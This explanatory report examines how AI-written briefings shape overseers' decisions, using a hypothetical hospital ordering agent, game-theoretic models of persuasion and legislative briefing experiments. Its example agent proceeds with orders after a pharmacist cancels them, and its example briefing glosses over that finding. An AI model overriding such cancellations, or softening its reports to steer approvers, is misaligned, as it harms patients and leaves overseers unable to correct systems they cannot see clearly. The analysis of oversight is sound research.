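# AI-written briefings and who shapes an overseer's judgment

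## Why do overseers read briefings instead of the record?

People who approve things often cannot examine them. A minister signs a regulation that specialists drafted, and a company director approves a product whose test results only engineers can follow. An *overseer* is a person with the authority to approve, reject or correct something, and in this report usually lacks the time or expertise to examine it directly. Overseers work from a *briefing*, a short account written so that they can decide without reading the full *record*, such as a bill, case file or log. Human staff have long written briefings, but AI systems now write some of them in both governments and companies, which gives the people who set up those systems some influence over what overseers believe.

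Suppose a company has built an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own using software tools, to reorder medicines for hospitals. The board must approve its release. One board member is a retired finance director who has never worked with software. The test record runs to 3,000 pages of simulated orders, failure tables, engineers' notes and comments from an outside tester. On page 1,912, an engineer notes that in 14 of 400 runs the agent continued with an order after a pharmacist had told it to cancel. The board member never sees that page. She has a two-page briefing that a language model produced from the record the night before, and she votes for release after reading in it that "Remaining issues are minor and under review," the closest it comes to mentioning the engineer's finding.

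Reading the 3,000-page record at two minutes a page would have taken her 100 hours, for one item on one agenda. In 1971 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon argued, in a passage that Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints, that where information is plentiful, most of the burden falls on the person who receives it, because it uses up their attention. He concluded that a computer or a new office saves the rest of an organisation attention only if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks", a rule that *Information and Attention* gives in full. A two-page briefing on the record easily passes that test, but it would pass even if it covered all the wrong things, because the rule concerns how much a filter takes in and gives out, not what it should keep.

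Experts have this problem too. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that had graded student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many of them tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The study consisted of four small workshops, but unlike the board member, the participants knew the subject and had the sample solutions.

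So she depends on the two pages, and several people shaped them. A vendor chose the language model, someone at the company decided which folders it could read, and a staff member typed the request. Each of them is a *configurer*, which here means anyone who sets how an AI briefing system works, whether a developer, a vendor, the deploying institution or the person who writes the prompt. Configurers influence the briefing partly through the *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request and that readers of its output often never see. Suppose this one reads: "Write for a busy executive. Be concise and constructive."

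The board member is supposed to be the *principal*, the person on whose behalf an agent, human or AI, acts or reports. But the briefing system also follows instructions from people who may want the release to go ahead. Even without a vote on the board, these people hold *informational power*, the ability to influence a decision by choosing what the decision-maker learns.

### Delegation before AI

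This dependence is much older than AI. Martin, a counterintelligence analyst using a pen name, defines intelligence in *AI and expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal, as "a delegation by decisionmakers of their senses and sense-making". Delegating the senses means having others collect information. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, so an officer recruits someone who can. Sense-making is turning that information into something a decision-maker can use, which policymakers and commanders lack the capacity to do themselves.

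The board member has delegated observation to the test engineers and sense-making to whoever or whatever writes the two pages. Unlike a president, who cannot inspect a foreign missile site, she is entitled to open the record at page 1,912 and needs only a reason to do so.

Finished briefings tend to leave out such reasons. According to The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, an intelligence analyst's final document usually omits the alternative hypotheses, the biases of the sources and the contingencies the analyst weighed against one another. This can happen without bad intent. The American intelligence estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons ran to 90 pages, which encouraged readers to rely on its summary, the Key Judgments. Qualifiers such as "we assess" dropped out of that summary while officials were reconciling the estimate with a parallel public paper, so its readers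 got a more confident text than the evidence warranted.

AI might fix some of this. The Cipher Brief argues that analysts with good AI tools can record every step of their work and hand over a searchable, auditable log instead of a polished summary. That would help a fellow analyst, but the board member would get another long record, and she would probably ask an AI system to search it for her.

*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), also from the CIA's journal, warns that analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight because the assessments sound authoritative, and may then pass on an illusion of understanding. If that is right, a human name on a briefing is less reassuring than it used to be, because the decision-maker delegates sense-making to an analyst who delegates some of it to AI.

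### What a language model does when it summarises

A language model writes a summary the same way it writes anything else. Software combines the system prompt, the request and the text of the record into one long sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the sequence, and this repeats until the summary is complete. Those probabilities were shaped by training on large amounts of text, and then on examples and ratings of good answers. Nothing in this procedure requires ranking the record's facts by their importance to the reader. The selection happens within the computation, which is affected by everything in the sequence, including the instructions. If the record is too long to process at once, the software may split it up or fetch only the passages that appear to match the request,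 so a page can be left out before the model starts writing.

The same compression occurs in research on *scalable oversight*, which means supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to check unaided. Most proposals use AI to help. For example, one model criticises another's work, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, or a monitoring model goes through an agent's *action log* (the automatic record of the steps it took) and flags suspicious steps. A person with authority often still has to decide whether to release, stop or correct the system, and that person gets a critique, a transcript or a page of flags, which is in practice a briefing.

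Ordinary oversight of AI has a similar structure. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides it into layers. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects a single AI-generated report, a system designer watches for declining performance across many reports, and a compliance officer can order the hospital to retrain the model. According to the paper, longer-term oversight is often based on aggregate data. A board has more authority than any of these people and is further from the individual case.

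### What an overseer needs

The most useful account of what the board member would need to do her job comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), who drew on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

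The first is causal power, meaning that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The board member can vote no, but if management would go ahead regardless, her vote would be what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, like a disconnected stop button. The second is epistemic access, or sufficient knowledge of the decision situation. She has to know roughly what the agent does, what could go wrong, what she can do about it and what would happen if she did. The third is self-control, the ability to settle on a course of action and carry it out, which a badly sleep-deprived person may lack. The fourth is fitting intentions. A director whose bonus depended on the launch date might meet the other three conditions and still be a poor overseer.

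All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. An overseer doesn't need perfect knowledge, so a two-page briefing can in principle be good enough.

A briefing mainly affects epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight, from training to time pressure, and link fourteen of them to epistemic access, far more than to any other condition. The factor closest to a briefing is the preselection of outputs for review, which they count as a help and link to epistemic access alone. In hiring, for example, a tool could set aside the applicants whom an AI system had obviously assessed fairly, leaving the overseer fewer cases to study. This can help, but only if the filter sets aside the right cases, and an overseer who sees only what remains is badly placed to tell whether it did. The board member has a real vote, a clear head and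 decent motives, but the faulty agent is still released because nothing in her two-page briefing gave her cause to object.

A briefing can also affect the other conditions. If it ends with two options, "approve" and "approve with monitoring", the board member may not think of delaying the release, though she still has the power to. Some experimental evidence links people's sense of what they know to their sense of what they can do. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. *Don't blame me* recommends that designers provide a meaningful choice along with any decision support. A better briefing would not be enough if the board had no real power to refuse.

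Relying on briefings also affects who can be blamed for a bad decision. According to Sterz and colleagues, moral responsibility depends on having causal power, epistemic access and self-control together. A board member whose briefing hid the cancelled orders lacked epistemic access, so it is hard to hold her fully responsible for the result, even though her name is on the approval. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight structures can create an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it. A board that decides on an unreliable briefing is in that position.

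Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act helps only partly here. It requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. In the 2024 version that Sterz and colleagues examined, its list of measures includes correctly interpreting a system's output but doesn't mention the system's input. They regard this as a shortcoming, and for briefings it is a serious one. The board member can easily interpret two pages of clear prose, but she cannot tell which parts of the record, and which instructions, went into them.

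### Error, slant and default

A briefing can fail an overseer in more than one way, and the remedies differ. The simplest failure is a factual error, such as a two-page briefing that lists 4 ignored cancellations when the record has 14. Anyone can find this mistake by comparing the briefing with the record, but someone has to do it.

Deliberate slant is harder to catch. A product manager who wants the launch to go ahead might add a line to the prompt asking the model to emphasise readiness. Every sentence in the briefing could still be true, so a check for false statements would find nothing. Formal models of advice explain how an accurate briefing can steer a decision. The evidence of slant would be in the prompt, if anyone kept it, and in what the briefing leaves out.

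Briefings can also leave things out because of defaults that nobody chose. No one at the company wanted the board to miss page 1,912. The vendor's engineers wanted readable summaries, the member of staff wanted two pages by morning, and none of them had examined how training affected what the model tended to select.

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some idea of what models tend to keep and leave out when they summarise. The researchers had 13 models, all from 2024 or earlier, summarise documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. They then measured which questions about each document a reader could still answer from the summary, assuming that a model under a tight limit drops what it treats as least important. With reports of clinical trials, the topic of the study and the condition under treatment survived even at 10 words. The study design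 and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more, so the shorter summaries lost much of what a reader would need to judge whether to believe the trial.

Only about a quarter of the trial reports discussed adverse effects, but the summaries of those reports covered them fairly consistently, so models don't always leave out safety problems, even when few reports mention them. The models' choices were stable from one run to the next. More troublingly, those choices matched the priorities of human experts only weakly, and asking a model what it considered important did not reveal what it would keep. The size of the mismatch with humans is uncertain because the comparison rests on 18 experts who rated general questions, with as few as three for the clinical trials. The models are also old by now, but a configurer who wanted to know what a current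 system leaves out would still be unwise to rely on asking it.

A default can also become a deliberate omission. This happens if the company learns that its two-page format regularly drops test failures, and keeps the format because boards approve more quickly that way. The board member can't tell this from the briefing, which looks the same as before. The people who can change the settings have informational power even if they leave the settings alone and don't intend to use it. How much of an overseer's judgment passes to the people who configure the AI system that writes her briefings, and what can she do about it if she is never going to read the record?

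## How can an accurate briefing steer a decision?

A configurer can influence a vote without saying anything false, because a short briefing has to leave out most of the record. Suppose the record on the hospital ordering agent contains ten important findings, all true. Five favour release, five count against it, and the briefing has room for three. Of the 120 possible selections, ten contain only favourable findings, ten contain only unfavourable ones, and 100 are mixed. Even the mixed briefings lean one way, since three findings can't split evenly.

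How much three favourable findings should impress the board member depends on how someone chose them. Suppose she thinks she is dealing either with this evenly split record or with a much better one, in which eight of the ten findings are favourable, and considers the two equally likely. If the three findings were drawn at random, the better record would produce an all-favourable briefing in 56 of 120 possible draws and the even one in only 10, so she could be about 85 per cent confident that she had the better record. But if a product manager picked the three most favourable findings, both records would produce an all-favourable briefing every time, as would a record with seven findings against release. In that case she has learned almost nothing from the briefing, and she would be misled only if she assumed the findings had been drawn at random.

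Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, describe how someone can mislead by selecting and arranging true statements. Economists and political scientists modelled this problem long before AI wrote briefings. In most of their models, a *sender* knows something that a *receiver* needs for a decision, and the two want somewhat different things. Here the receiver is the board member, and the sender is a configurer with a stake in the vote.

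### Why an uninformed overseer follows advice

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a principal and an agent face several projects that look alike until investigated. Each can put effort into finding out what the projects would yield. The principal learns everything with probability *E* and otherwise nothing, and the agent does the same with probability *e*.

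If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite project, which earns her a profit *B*. If only the agent is informed, he recommends his own favourite. On average this earns her a fraction α of *B*, where α measures how closely their interests match. She accepts the recommendation, because a blind choice of her own might hit a disastrous project. Her expected payoff is therefore:

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − the cost of her own effort

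Suppose the board member has a 5 per cent chance of understanding the record herself, and the staff have a 90 per cent chance. She then makes an informed choice 5 per cent of the time and approves whatever the staff propose about 86 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, nobody knows enough to propose anything. She has all the formal authority but hardly any real authority. No one needs to deceive her for this to happen, because when she doesn't understand the record, her best option is to approve what the staff propose.

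Overload and urgency make matters worse. A principal with many activities to supervise has less time for each. In a version of the model where she can start investigating only once a proposal arrives, she investigates less when the product will soon be out of date. Aghion and Tirole remark that company directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. A board member who first hears about the ordering agent from a briefing written the night before is in the same position.

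The result depends on the basic model's assumption that the agent's favourite project is never worse for the principal than doing nothing. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider the case where one of the serious candidates would lose her money. If the agent can prove what he knows, she can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled out the harmful project, so her formal authority is useful even though she is uninformed. A director could likewise withhold her vote until someone produced evidence that the ordering agent stops when a pharmacist cancels. She could do this without reading 3,000 pages, but she would have to suspect that this kind of failure was possible.

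The agent in this model is a person with private benefits, such as better career prospects or less work. A language model gets no bonus that depends on the vote, but the people who instruct it may. To the extent that its summaries reflect their instructions, those people gain the real authority that the board member gives up.

### What a vague report can still convey

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied what information gets through in what economists call cheap talk, where the sender can say anything without penalty and the receiver can't check it. The sender knows the value of some quantity and sends a message about it. The receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. Each knows how the other's preferences differ from their own.

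Suppose the quantity is the share of the agent's orders that a human ought to check, and every value from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. The board wants to set the right share. The product manager, who has to pay for the checks, always wants ten points less. If the board took exact figures on trust, the manager would subtract ten points. A board that expected this would add ten back, the manager would then subtract 20, and soon the figures would mean nothing.

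A vaguer report can still be credible. Suppose the manager says "light checks" when the right share is below 70 per cent and "heavy checks" when it is above. The board then sets checks at the middle of the reported range, which is 35 or 85 per cent. When the right share is exactly 70, the manager would like 60, which is 25 points from either level, so he has nothing to gain by lying. He prefers 35 when the right share is below 70 and 85 when it is above, so he reports honestly in those cases too. Both labels are accurate, but a system that needs human checks on 68 per cent of its orders gets them on only 35 per cent.

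Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium, the sender divides the range into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth lies in. An equilibrium is a pattern in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found and repaired mistakes in the proof, and the theorem stands.) Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. In the example, a gap of ten points allows at most two labels. A gap of one point would allow up to seven, and with a gap of 25 points or more the manager could tell the board nothing useful.

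People seem to be somewhat more candid than the theory predicts. In the laboratory experiments in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, less information passed when senders' and receivers' preferences diverged, as predicted, but senders consistently revealed more than they would have if they cared only about their payoffs. A staff member might include an awkward detail out of honesty, but whether a configured AI system does so depends on how it was trained and what its instructions encourage.

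The theory also assumes a simple world in which everything depends on one number. Aybas and Callander (2024) changed that assumption in *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, where the receiver has many possible actions and much about their effects is unknown. In one equilibrium of their model, the outcome is exactly what the expert would have chosen with full authority to decide. In Crawford and Sobel's simpler setting, the equilibrium outcomes favour the receiver. The release of a hospital ordering agent looks more like the complex case because it involves many possible restrictions and failure modes. That is bad for the board unless its interests are close to the expert's.

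Doing a little research of her own won't necessarily help the overseer either. In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2010) gave the decision-maker some imperfect information of her own and found that the expert might then convey less.

### What a sceptical reader can learn from silence

Briefings can be checked against a record, so they aren't pure cheap talk. Suppose the product manager can leave things out but won't risk stating anything false. Paul Milgrom analysed senders of this kind in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), and he and John Roberts returned to them in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). They showed that, under the right conditions, the receiver can get the whole truth from a sender who would prefer to hide it.

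Suppose that in 400 test runs the agent could have ignored 0, 4, 14 or 40 cancellations, and that the board member considers these equally likely. A manager whose system ignored none will say so. If the briefing omits the number, the board member can therefore infer that it is 4, 14 or 40, which average about 19. A manager with 4 would rather report it than have the board assume 19, so he reports it too. Silence then means 14 or 40, which average 27, so a manager with 14 also reports his number. Only a manager with 40 has nothing to gain by reporting it, so the board member needs only to assume the worst about anything the briefing leaves out.

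For this to work, she must be sceptical, but she must also know that the manager has the figure and which way he wants to sway her judgment, and be able to have his claims checked. Milgrom and Roberts found that a sophisticated, well-informed decision-maker may learn everything from a single interested party. For less capable readers, competition between informants can sometimes compensate, though whether it would help with AI briefings is a separate question.

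The board member reading her two-page briefing is far from meeting these conditions. She has never heard of the cancellation test, so she can't infer anything from its absence. Lack of space could also explain any omission, since even a perfectly fair writer with ten findings and room for three has to leave out seven.

AI summaries further weaken the inference that missing information is bad news. If a system routinely omits some kind of detail, such as the statistical significance of a trial's results, whether it is favorable or not, a reader who assumes the worst will often be wrong. She needs to know what the system normally includes before she can sensibly treat an omission as a bad sign.

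### Sixty approvals from thirty sound systems

The product manager in these examples decides what to reveal after learning the facts. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the sender instead chooses a reporting rule in advance and sticks to it. The receiver knows the rule, sees the report and updates her beliefs correctly. In the paper's main example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must report the result to a judge, who knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor can design the investigation so that a rational judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants.

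The same arithmetic applies to the board. Suppose that 100 AI systems come up for approval over several years and 30 of them are sound, but the board member can't tell which. She approves a system if at least half of the systems with the same report are sound. Without a briefing, she rejects all 100 because fewer than half are sound. With a fully honest briefing, she approves the 30 sound ones.

A configurer who wants approvals can get more of them than an honest briefing would. The briefing could report "no serious concern" for all 30 sound systems and 30 of the 70 unsound ones, and "serious concern" for the other 40. Exactly half of the systems with the favourable report are sound, so the overseer approves all 60.

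A briefing can steer a decision without containing a lie. Its instructions might define a serious concern as a fault in more than 5 per cent of test runs. The ordering agent ignored a cancellation in 14 of 400 runs, or 3.5 per cent, so "no serious concern" is accurate under that definition.

| Briefing | Systems approved | Unsound systems approved | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
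| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Fully honest | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Slanted, and she knows the rule | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Favourable for every system, and she believes it is honest | 100 | 70 | 30 |

If every correct decision counts equally, the slanted briefing doesn't help her. She makes 70 correct decisions with or without it, but her 30 errors change from rejecting sound systems to approving unsound ones. Her approvals rise from none to 60, even though she knows exactly what the configurer is doing.

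If she thinks the rule is honest, her votes don't change as long as the configurer keeps to the same rule, but she will be certain that systems are sound when they have only an even chance of being so, and she may skip precautions. The greater danger is that the configurer no longer has to stop at 30 unsound systems. Each additional one that gets a favourable report is another she wrongly approves. If every system gets a favourable report, she approves them all and is right 30 times out of 100, far worse than if she had read nothing.

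The slanted rule is hard to spot, partly because its warnings are always right. All 40 systems reported as a serious concern are unsound, so an auditor who looked only at the warnings would be impressed. The rule is also hard to spot because it doesn't require a long or detailed briefing. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can achieve with a bare recommendation anything they can achieve with an elaborate report.

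How much the configurer gains from a briefing depends on what the board member already believes. If 60 of the 100 systems were sound, the board member would approve them all without a briefing. Informative reports could only reduce the number of approvals, so the configurer's best briefing would convey nothing. A sentence like "Remaining issues are minor and under review" comes close to this. If a company's board approves things by default, bland prose may be more of a danger than slanted evidence.

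The sender also has to know how cautious the receiver is. Robertson extended the courtroom example to a judge who dislikes losses more than she values equal gains, and showed that a prosecutor who underestimates this can't persuade her at all. If the board member privately requires 60 per cent of the systems in a group to be sound, a configurer who planned for 50 gets no approvals, because she rejects the whole group.

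A receiver who can commit to a rule in advance is better protected. If she could commit to approving only when at least three-quarters of the systems with a given report were sound, the configurer's best rule would give a favourable report to 40 systems, only 10 of them unsound. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that if the receiver commits to the sender's least favourite action whenever any doubt remains, the sender's best response is full disclosure. A board would then have to reject every system it had the slightest doubt about. Few boards could keep to that rule, particularly when a system was probably sound.

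Extra checking helps her only if the configurer can't adjust the reporting rule in response. A favourable report leaves her at even odds, so any further information is useful. Suppose she has an outside engineer test every system with a favourable report, and the tests expose half of the unsound ones, 15 of 30. Her correct decisions rise from 70 to 85. But a configurer who knows about the tests beforehand can extend the favourable report to 60 unsound systems. The tests then expose 30, she approves the other 30 along with the 30 sound systems, and her correct decisions fall back to 70.

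### Is a system prompt a commitment?

Frechette (2017) sorts these models by whether the receiver can verify messages and whether the sender can commit to a rule. In cheap talk, neither is possible. In Milgrom's disclosure models, the receiver can verify messages but the sender can't commit. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender can commit but the messages need not be verifiable. None of this work deals with language models, so placing AI briefings in any of these categories is an inference.

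A fixed system prompt resembles a commitment in some ways. The configurer can write it before seeing the record, and it then applies to every record. Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples of realistic commitment include a school that adopts a coarse grading policy and a rating agency that chooses a procedure for scoring hospitals. A company that uses one prompt for all its product releases does something similar.

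But in their model the receiver observes the rule. The board member has never seen the system prompt, and reading it wouldn't help much, because the rule that matters is how the briefing system actually behaves. That also depends on the AI model and can change when the vendor updates it. Nobody could tell from "Be concise and constructive" that 30 of 70 unsound systems will get a favourable report. To find that out, someone would have to run the briefing system on many records whose quality they already knew, and the configurer may never have done so.

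A staff member who dislikes the first draft can also change the prompt and run the system again, and the board sees only the version the staff member liked. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* covers a similar case, in which a central bank normally reports according to an official rule but a political leader sometimes substitutes their own message. The firm reading the report can't tell whether it follows the rule or came from the leader.

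Suppose managers replace one briefing in five with a favourable one. On average, tampering alone gives 14 of the 70 unsound systems a favourable report. The board member will tolerate 30, so the official rule can let through only 16 more. If managers replace half of the briefings, tampering alone gives 35 unsound systems a favourable report, and she should reject everything, however honest the official rule is. A configurer whose reader knows about the tampering therefore has a selfish reason to want a prompt that nobody can secretly alter, but that reason disappears if the reader doesn't suspect tampering.

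Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender who can commit to a rule does at least as well as under any other form of communication between the same parties. The maximum in the example is therefore 60 approvals, but only if the reader understands the rule and reasons correctly from it. If the reader takes the briefing at face value, the maximum is 100. A configurer could probably sway a busy director more than the model predicts. The model's most useful lesson for her is that the wording of one briefing matters less than how often the briefing system uses that wording for unsound systems.

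### The case for relying on specialists

Dependence on informants would be a plain loss if the overseer could be just as well informed without them. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987) make the case for dependence in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*. They wanted to explain why a legislature would adopt a rule that lets members accept or reject a committee's bill but not amend it, even though the majority seems to give up power for nothing.

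Gilligan and Krehbiel explain that expertise takes effort, and committee members have less reason to study a policy if the full chamber will use what they learn to rewrite the bill to suit itself. They found that rules that restrict amendments can encourage committees to gather information and can lead to better-informed policies that benefit both the committee and the chamber. A chamber that cares only about its own interests may therefore choose to limit its own power to amend bills.

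The chamber can gain by accepting a slightly biased bill from an informed committee. Suppose that without expert advice the chamber misses its target by ten points in one direction or the other, and that the harm equals the square of the miss, so each decision does it 100 units of harm. An informed committee would hit its own target, which is four points from the chamber's, and the harm to the chamber would be only 16. The chamber would do better still if it could learn what the committee knows and then amend the bill, but the committee would expect this and might not do the work. Accepting the bill unamended is better for the chamber than deciding without advice as long as the committee's target is less than ten points from its own.

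Aghion and Tirole reached a similar conclusion about companies. In their model, a subordinate puts in less effort when the boss is more likely to be informed, because an informed boss may overrule him. He may also withhold what he already knows if their interests differ enough. The best-designed organisations in the model always keep the boss somewhat overloaded, because an overloaded boss can credibly promise not to interfere.

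The argument from effort gives the board no reason to defer to a language model, which will summarise 3,000 pages whether or not the board might overrule its recommendation. The argument applies better to people. The engineer who wrote up the 14 ignored cancellations might not bother next time if nobody acts on such findings, or might keep quiet if reporting them only invites interference.

The other half of the case, that an informed choice with a small bias beats a blind one, also holds for AI systems. But a legislature usually has a fair idea of where its committees stand, because their members belong to parties and have voting records. The board member has no comparable information about the people who configured her briefing. If their priorities are four points from hers, she should follow it. If they are 14 points away, following it would produce a loss of 196, and she would do better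 to decide blind.

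## How much do briefings change what legislators do?

Models of advice are built on the assumption that a briefing can change an overseer's decision. Legislatures are among the few places where researchers have tested this on people with real authority. The political scientist Adam Zelizer used a lottery to decide which legislators would hear about which bills. He needed the lottery because party leaders and committees choose whom to inform and when, so comparing well-informed legislators with badly informed ones wouldn't show whether briefings change decisions.

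*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) describes three experiments in an unnamed American state legislature. For the first, in 2015, Zelizer worked as an intern for its Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group of members interested in veterans' affairs. He prepared briefings on 16 veterans bills and randomly assigned four to each of 76 legislators, about three-quarters of the lower house. He met each legislator individually, gave them about a page of research on each bill, and discussed the problem it addressed, its cost and how it would change the law. All 76 agreed to meet, though one did so by phone and an assistant stood in for another. In a podcast interview, Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), he recalled that discussing the four bills took about 15 minutes.

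Zelizer's main measure was cosponsorship, which means publicly adding one's name to a colleague's bill. Legislators cosponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills he had briefed them on and 8.1 per cent of the bills he had not, a difference of 5.4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 9.6). Adjusting for each bill's popularity and each legislator's habits gave a difference of 5.0 points (1.6 to 8.4). The adjusted difference is an increase of about 60 per cent over the baseline, and this is the headline figure in the published version, Zelizer's *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018). The adjusted interval ranges from a 20 per cent increase to a doubling.

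Briefings raised cosponsorship by five percentage points, or one extra cosponsor for every 20 bill briefings. Each meeting covered four bills, so Zelizer gained about one signature for every five meetings, or roughly 15 in all. In the interview, he understated this result, saying that talking to 20 legislators had won one extra cosponsor.

### A warning about a flawed bill

One of the 16 bills contained a drafting error serious enough that powerful lobbyists opposed it, and Zelizer's briefings on the bill were critical. The sponsor later removed the offending provisions and called for cosponsors during the floor debate. Of the legislators who had not heard the critical briefings, 78 per cent cosponsored the bill and 93 per cent voted for it. Among those who had heard them, cosponsorship was 16 percentage points lower and support in the vote 17 points lower.

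Some of the briefed legislators seem to have held back because of a flaw in the bill that the sponsor had corrected by the time of the vote. Zelizer finds it reassuring that legislators responded to a flaw, but this would also mean that an accurate briefing went on influencing them after it was out of date.

This result depends on about three people, however. The percentages imply that Zelizer briefed 21 legislators on the bill and that 13 of them cosponsored it, when about 16 would have done so at the unbriefed rate. He also singled out the bill after the fact, which he acknowledges makes a chance finding more likely.

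The same bill distorts the headline figure of 60 per cent, because it attracted 56 of the 115 cosponsorships in the experiment. On the other 15 bills, the counts imply cosponsorship rates of about 4 per cent without a briefing and 10 per cent with one. The briefings more than doubled cosponsorship, but from a very low level. The absolute increase of five or six percentage points is a steadier guide to the effect than the headline figure.

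### Did legislators learn anything?

There is modest evidence that Zelizer's briefings did more than remind legislators that certain bills existed. He compared bills that reached the floor, which every member would presumably have noticed, with bills that didn't. If awareness were the whole explanation, the briefings should have had no effect on the first group, but the effect was 5.8 points there and 5.2 points for the rest. The evidence is modest because only six bills reached the floor and he had no comparison group in which he mentioned a bill without explaining it.

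In *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* (2025), Zelizer, Elizabeth Dorssom and Patricia Kirkland also measured legislators' beliefs about what bills would cost, and found them inaccurate and biased. Expert research made those beliefs more accurate and brought legislators' positions more closely into line with them. Legislators were about as good at learning from the research as members of the public. By the time they voted, however, they appeared to rely on accurate beliefs, which the researchers credit to the legislative process. An early briefing may therefore matter less once hearings and debates have also informed legislators.

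In the 2015 experiment, the briefings mainly moved legislators who were already inclined to agree. Zelizer estimated this inclination from the share of a sponsor's other bills that each legislator had cosponsored. A briefing made little difference when that share was low. When it was near the average of 17 per cent, legislators cosponsored 10.7 per cent of the bills he briefed them on and 5.1 per cent of the others. The gap was wider among closer allies of the sponsor.

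One explanation, from signalling theory, is that people trust information more when it seems to come from someone with similar aims. Another is that a briefing makes everyone slightly more favourable, but only those already close to signing go on to sign. If so, the sceptics' opinions moved too, but cosponsorship was too crude a measure to detect the change.

The pattern is uncertain. It was statistically clear only when Zelizer measured sympathy using cosponsorships from the same session, which the briefings could have affected. When he used the previous session's records, which excluded first-term members, his estimates were in the same direction, but the true value might well be zero.

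Zelizer concludes that better information can polarise a legislature by helping legislators act on their existing leanings. In his third experiment, however, a bipartisan caucus of first-term members chose bills at random and discussed them as a group, and this raised cosponsorship most among members of the party opposite the sponsor's. He isn't sure why. One possibility is that legislators are normally warier of the other party's bills because they are less certain what is in them, and that discussion made them less wary.

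### Following an informed colleague

A briefing can also affect legislators who never receive it, because they may follow a better-informed colleague who did. This is called *cue-taking*. In interview studies from the 1970s, members of Congress said it mattered for between 40 and 75 per cent of their votes. These figures are hard to interpret because legislators tend to consult like-minded colleagues, and might have voted the same way without them.

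In 2016, Zelizer repeated his experiment in the same legislature with 81 legislators and 16 new bills. Most members shared office suites, with their assistants in a common room. This time he arranged the lottery so that no two legislators in a suite received a briefing on the same bill. If a legislator was more likely to cosponsor a bill after an officemate was briefed on it, the briefing's influence had probably spread between them.

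Combining both years, Zelizer estimated that a legislator's own briefing raised cosponsorship by 4.5 points and an officemate's briefing raised it by 3.5. Nearly all of the officemate effect came from bills that reached the floor, where it was 8.6 points, against 0.3 for bills that died in committee. This is what one would expect if legislators look for guidance only when they have to vote. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog in October 2019, Zelizer reported that the effects of legislators' own briefings appeared about eight or nine weeks into the session, and those of officemates' briefings after ten to twelve.

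That summary described the article he had just published, *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019), and still put the indirect effect at 80 per cent of the direct one, but in the Niskanen Center interview he said about 60 per cent. He gave no reason for the change, though rounding could account for the whole difference. In the interview he spoke of one new cosponsor for every 20 direct briefings and one for every 33 briefings of an officemate, which correspond to effects of 5 and 3 percentage points instead of 4.5 and 3.5.

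Neither percentage is at all precise. The *Supplementary Materials for "Is Position-Taking Contagious?"* (2018) give results for each year separately, and the years look very different. The table shows standard errors in brackets, and a rough 95 per cent interval extends two standard errors either side of the estimate.

| Experiment | Effect of own briefing (points) | Effect of officemate's briefing (points) | Indirect effect as a share of direct |
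|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4.3 (2.2) | 0.0 (1.9) | 0% |
| 2016 | 4.4 (3.7) | 6.4 (3.0) | about 145% |
| Both | 4.5 (1.9) | 3.5 (1.6) | 79% |

The 80 per cent figure thus combines a year with no indirect effect and a year in which the indirect effect was larger than the direct one. The 2015 estimates leave out an adjustment for individual legislators that the other two rows include. The 2016 experiment deserves more weight on this question because Zelizer designed it to answer it. Cue-taking probably did occur in this legislature, but these experiments don't establish whether its effect was a quarter of a briefing's or equal to it.

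In *Expertise, Networks, and Interpersonal Influence in Congress* (2020), Christian Fong found evidence of it on a larger scale in the United States Congress. Legislators who join a committee soon know more about its subject than most of their colleagues do. Most join just after an election, when much else is changing, so Fong used 289 mid-session appointments between 1979 and 2015, which usually happened because someone had died, resigned or switched committees. He measured how often each new member voted the same way on the committee's business as colleagues who had often cosponsored the member's bills, before and after the appointment. He then compared the change with that in similar pairs in which neither person had joined the committee.

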